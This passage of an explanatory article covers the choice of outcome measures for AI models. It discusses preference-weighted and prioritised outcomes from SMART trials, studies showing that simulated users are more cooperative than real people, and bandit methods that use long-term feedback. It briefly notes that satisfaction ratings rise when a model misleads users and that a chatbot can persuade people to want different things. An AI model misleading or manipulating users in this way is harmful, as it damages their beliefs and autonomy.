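Researchers have no agreed outcome for assistants like the one in I-SPY2, and each candidate measure can reward the wrong thing. Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect, but they rise when a model misleads people. Task success leaves out side effects and whatever the user failed to learn. Learning matters little to someone who just wants a letter translated. Return visits can mean that the assistant is useful or that the user has become dependent on it, and a pupil who has mastered a topic may have no reason to come back. Researchers could also ask people weeks later whether they are glad the assistant helped them as it did. This would catch regrets that took time to appear but would miss false beliefs that people still hold.

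Statisticians have developed two ways of handling several outcomes at once. One, from *A Flexible Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Into Q-Learning* (Zitovsky, Wilson and Kosorok, 2023), defines utility as a weighted sum of the outcomes and lets the weights differ between patients. The method is partly based on a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART) for chronic back pain, in which a treatment may relieve pain but cause fatigue or cloud thinking. Patients rank the outcomes and answer 12 questions, each a choice between two sets of outcomes. The method uses the answers to estimate each patient's weights.

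Suppose a full solution scores 0.9 for finishing today's work and 0.4 for later learning, while a hint scores 0.6 and 0.7. For a user who weights finishing at 0.8 and learning at 0.2, the solution has a utility of 0.80 and the hint 0.62. For a user with the opposite weights, the solution has a utility of 0.50 and the hint 0.68. A single reward for all users would serve one of the two users badly.

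Zitovsky and colleagues also explain why reported satisfaction is a poor substitute for utility. If people give a thumbs-up whenever their utility is above zero, a response worth 1 to everyone gets 100% approval, while a response worth 10 to nine people in ten and −1 to the tenth gets only 90%, although its average utility is 8.9. The researchers have tested their method only in simulations, and it assumes that, for patients with the same history, the choice of treatment does not affect what they want. That assumption is less safe for a chatbot, which can talk people into wanting something else.

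*Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* (Duke, Laber and colleagues, 2024) ranks the outcomes instead of weighting them. It applies this to a SMART on HIV prevention whose outcomes were, in order of priority, risky sex, regular testing and confidence about using condoms. Each outcome has a threshold below which a difference is too small to matter. The method keeps the regimes that come within the threshold of the best result on the top outcome, then checks those on the next outcome, and so on. If none of the remaining regimes comes close enough to the best result on some outcome, it picks the one that does best on that outcome.

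The table applies this to three invented versions of an assistant, with thresholds of 0.1 percentage points for serious harm, 5 points for the test and 0.2 for satisfaction.

| Version | Conversations with serious harm | Later test score | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 63 | 4.1 |
| B | 0.1% | 61 | 4.5 |
| C | 0.8% | 65 | 4.8 |

Version C fails on harm, although it leads on the other two measures. A and B both come within five points of the best test score. Neither comes within 0.2 of the best satisfaction rating, so the method selects B, which has the higher rating of the two. Someone still has to choose the ranking and thresholds, but users and regulators could see and dispute those choices, which is harder when they are hidden in a reward model.

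### How far simulated users match real ones

Simulated users are much cheaper than a trial, and several methods for training on whole conversations depend on them. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of how closely users' behaviour, ratings and success rates matched those of people. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people. The simulators also rated the agents too generously. The people were playing customers from a script, so the gap with real customers could be different.

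In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer the assistant that results from training with a simulator, which matters more for training. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversations with different simulators, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. When the simulator was a language model told to play a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 50.6% of the time, which was not a detectable gain. When the simulator was fine-tuned on real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time. In automated tests, a larger fine-tuned simulator improved the assistant further, but a larger role-playing one didn't.

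The two studies seem to disagree about fine-tuned simulators. UserLM-8B, which other researchers had also trained on real users' messages, scored only 62.0 on the index used by Zhou and colleagues, below most well-known general-purpose models. The tasks probably explain much of this, since scripted customer service differs from the open-ended chats used to train such simulators. Researchers should therefore test a simulator on the kind of conversation they will use it for. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes more optimistically that simulators given detailed user profiles can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants.

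None of these results covers what happens after the conversation. A simulated pupil doesn't forget the lesson by week 12 or lose the habit of working alone unless someone has built those effects in, in which case the result only reflects the designer's assumptions. Simulators are more useful for deciding which versions to test with real people.

### Letting long-term results choose among a few policies

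Developers can also use plentiful short-term feedback for most of the training and reserve scarce long-term feedback for a smaller decision. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) first uses short-term feedback to train a small family of policies that differ in one setting, such as how much weight they give to harmlessness. It then uses long-term feedback to choose which policy each type of user gets.

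Their argument for this rests on a bound on how far an estimate of long-term performance can be from the truth, which is proportional to

√[(KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of long-term observations and 1 − δ is the confidence level. KL(Q ‖ P) measures how far the starting guess P is from the best long-term policy Q. Short-term training brings P closer to Q, so the same accuracy requires fewer long-term observations. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, short-term data were enough to learn 49 of them, which reduced the number of long-term observations needed by about 98%.

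In one experiment, a language model played different kinds of user, such as a child or an expert, and rated each of the assistant's replies. After five turns, another model judged whether the user would be satisfied with the whole conversation. Choosing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness separately for each kind of user produced the highest final satisfaction. Optimising the ratings of single replies did worse, because some harmful replies were acceptable on their own but spoiled the conversation.

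The experiment is a useful demonstration, but its "long term" was five simulated turns. The method also treats each long-term choice as a separate problem, so it doesn't account for how one month's policy changes the user who arrives the next month. And long-term feedback can only be used to select among the policies that short-term training has produced, so it can't lead to a policy that asks a question first if every policy in the family answers immediately.

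This approach would work well with a SMART because a SMART can compare only a few options at each stage. Developers could train several tutoring policies on ordinary preferences, make sure they open lessons differently, and use the week-12 test results to choose which policy to use for which students.
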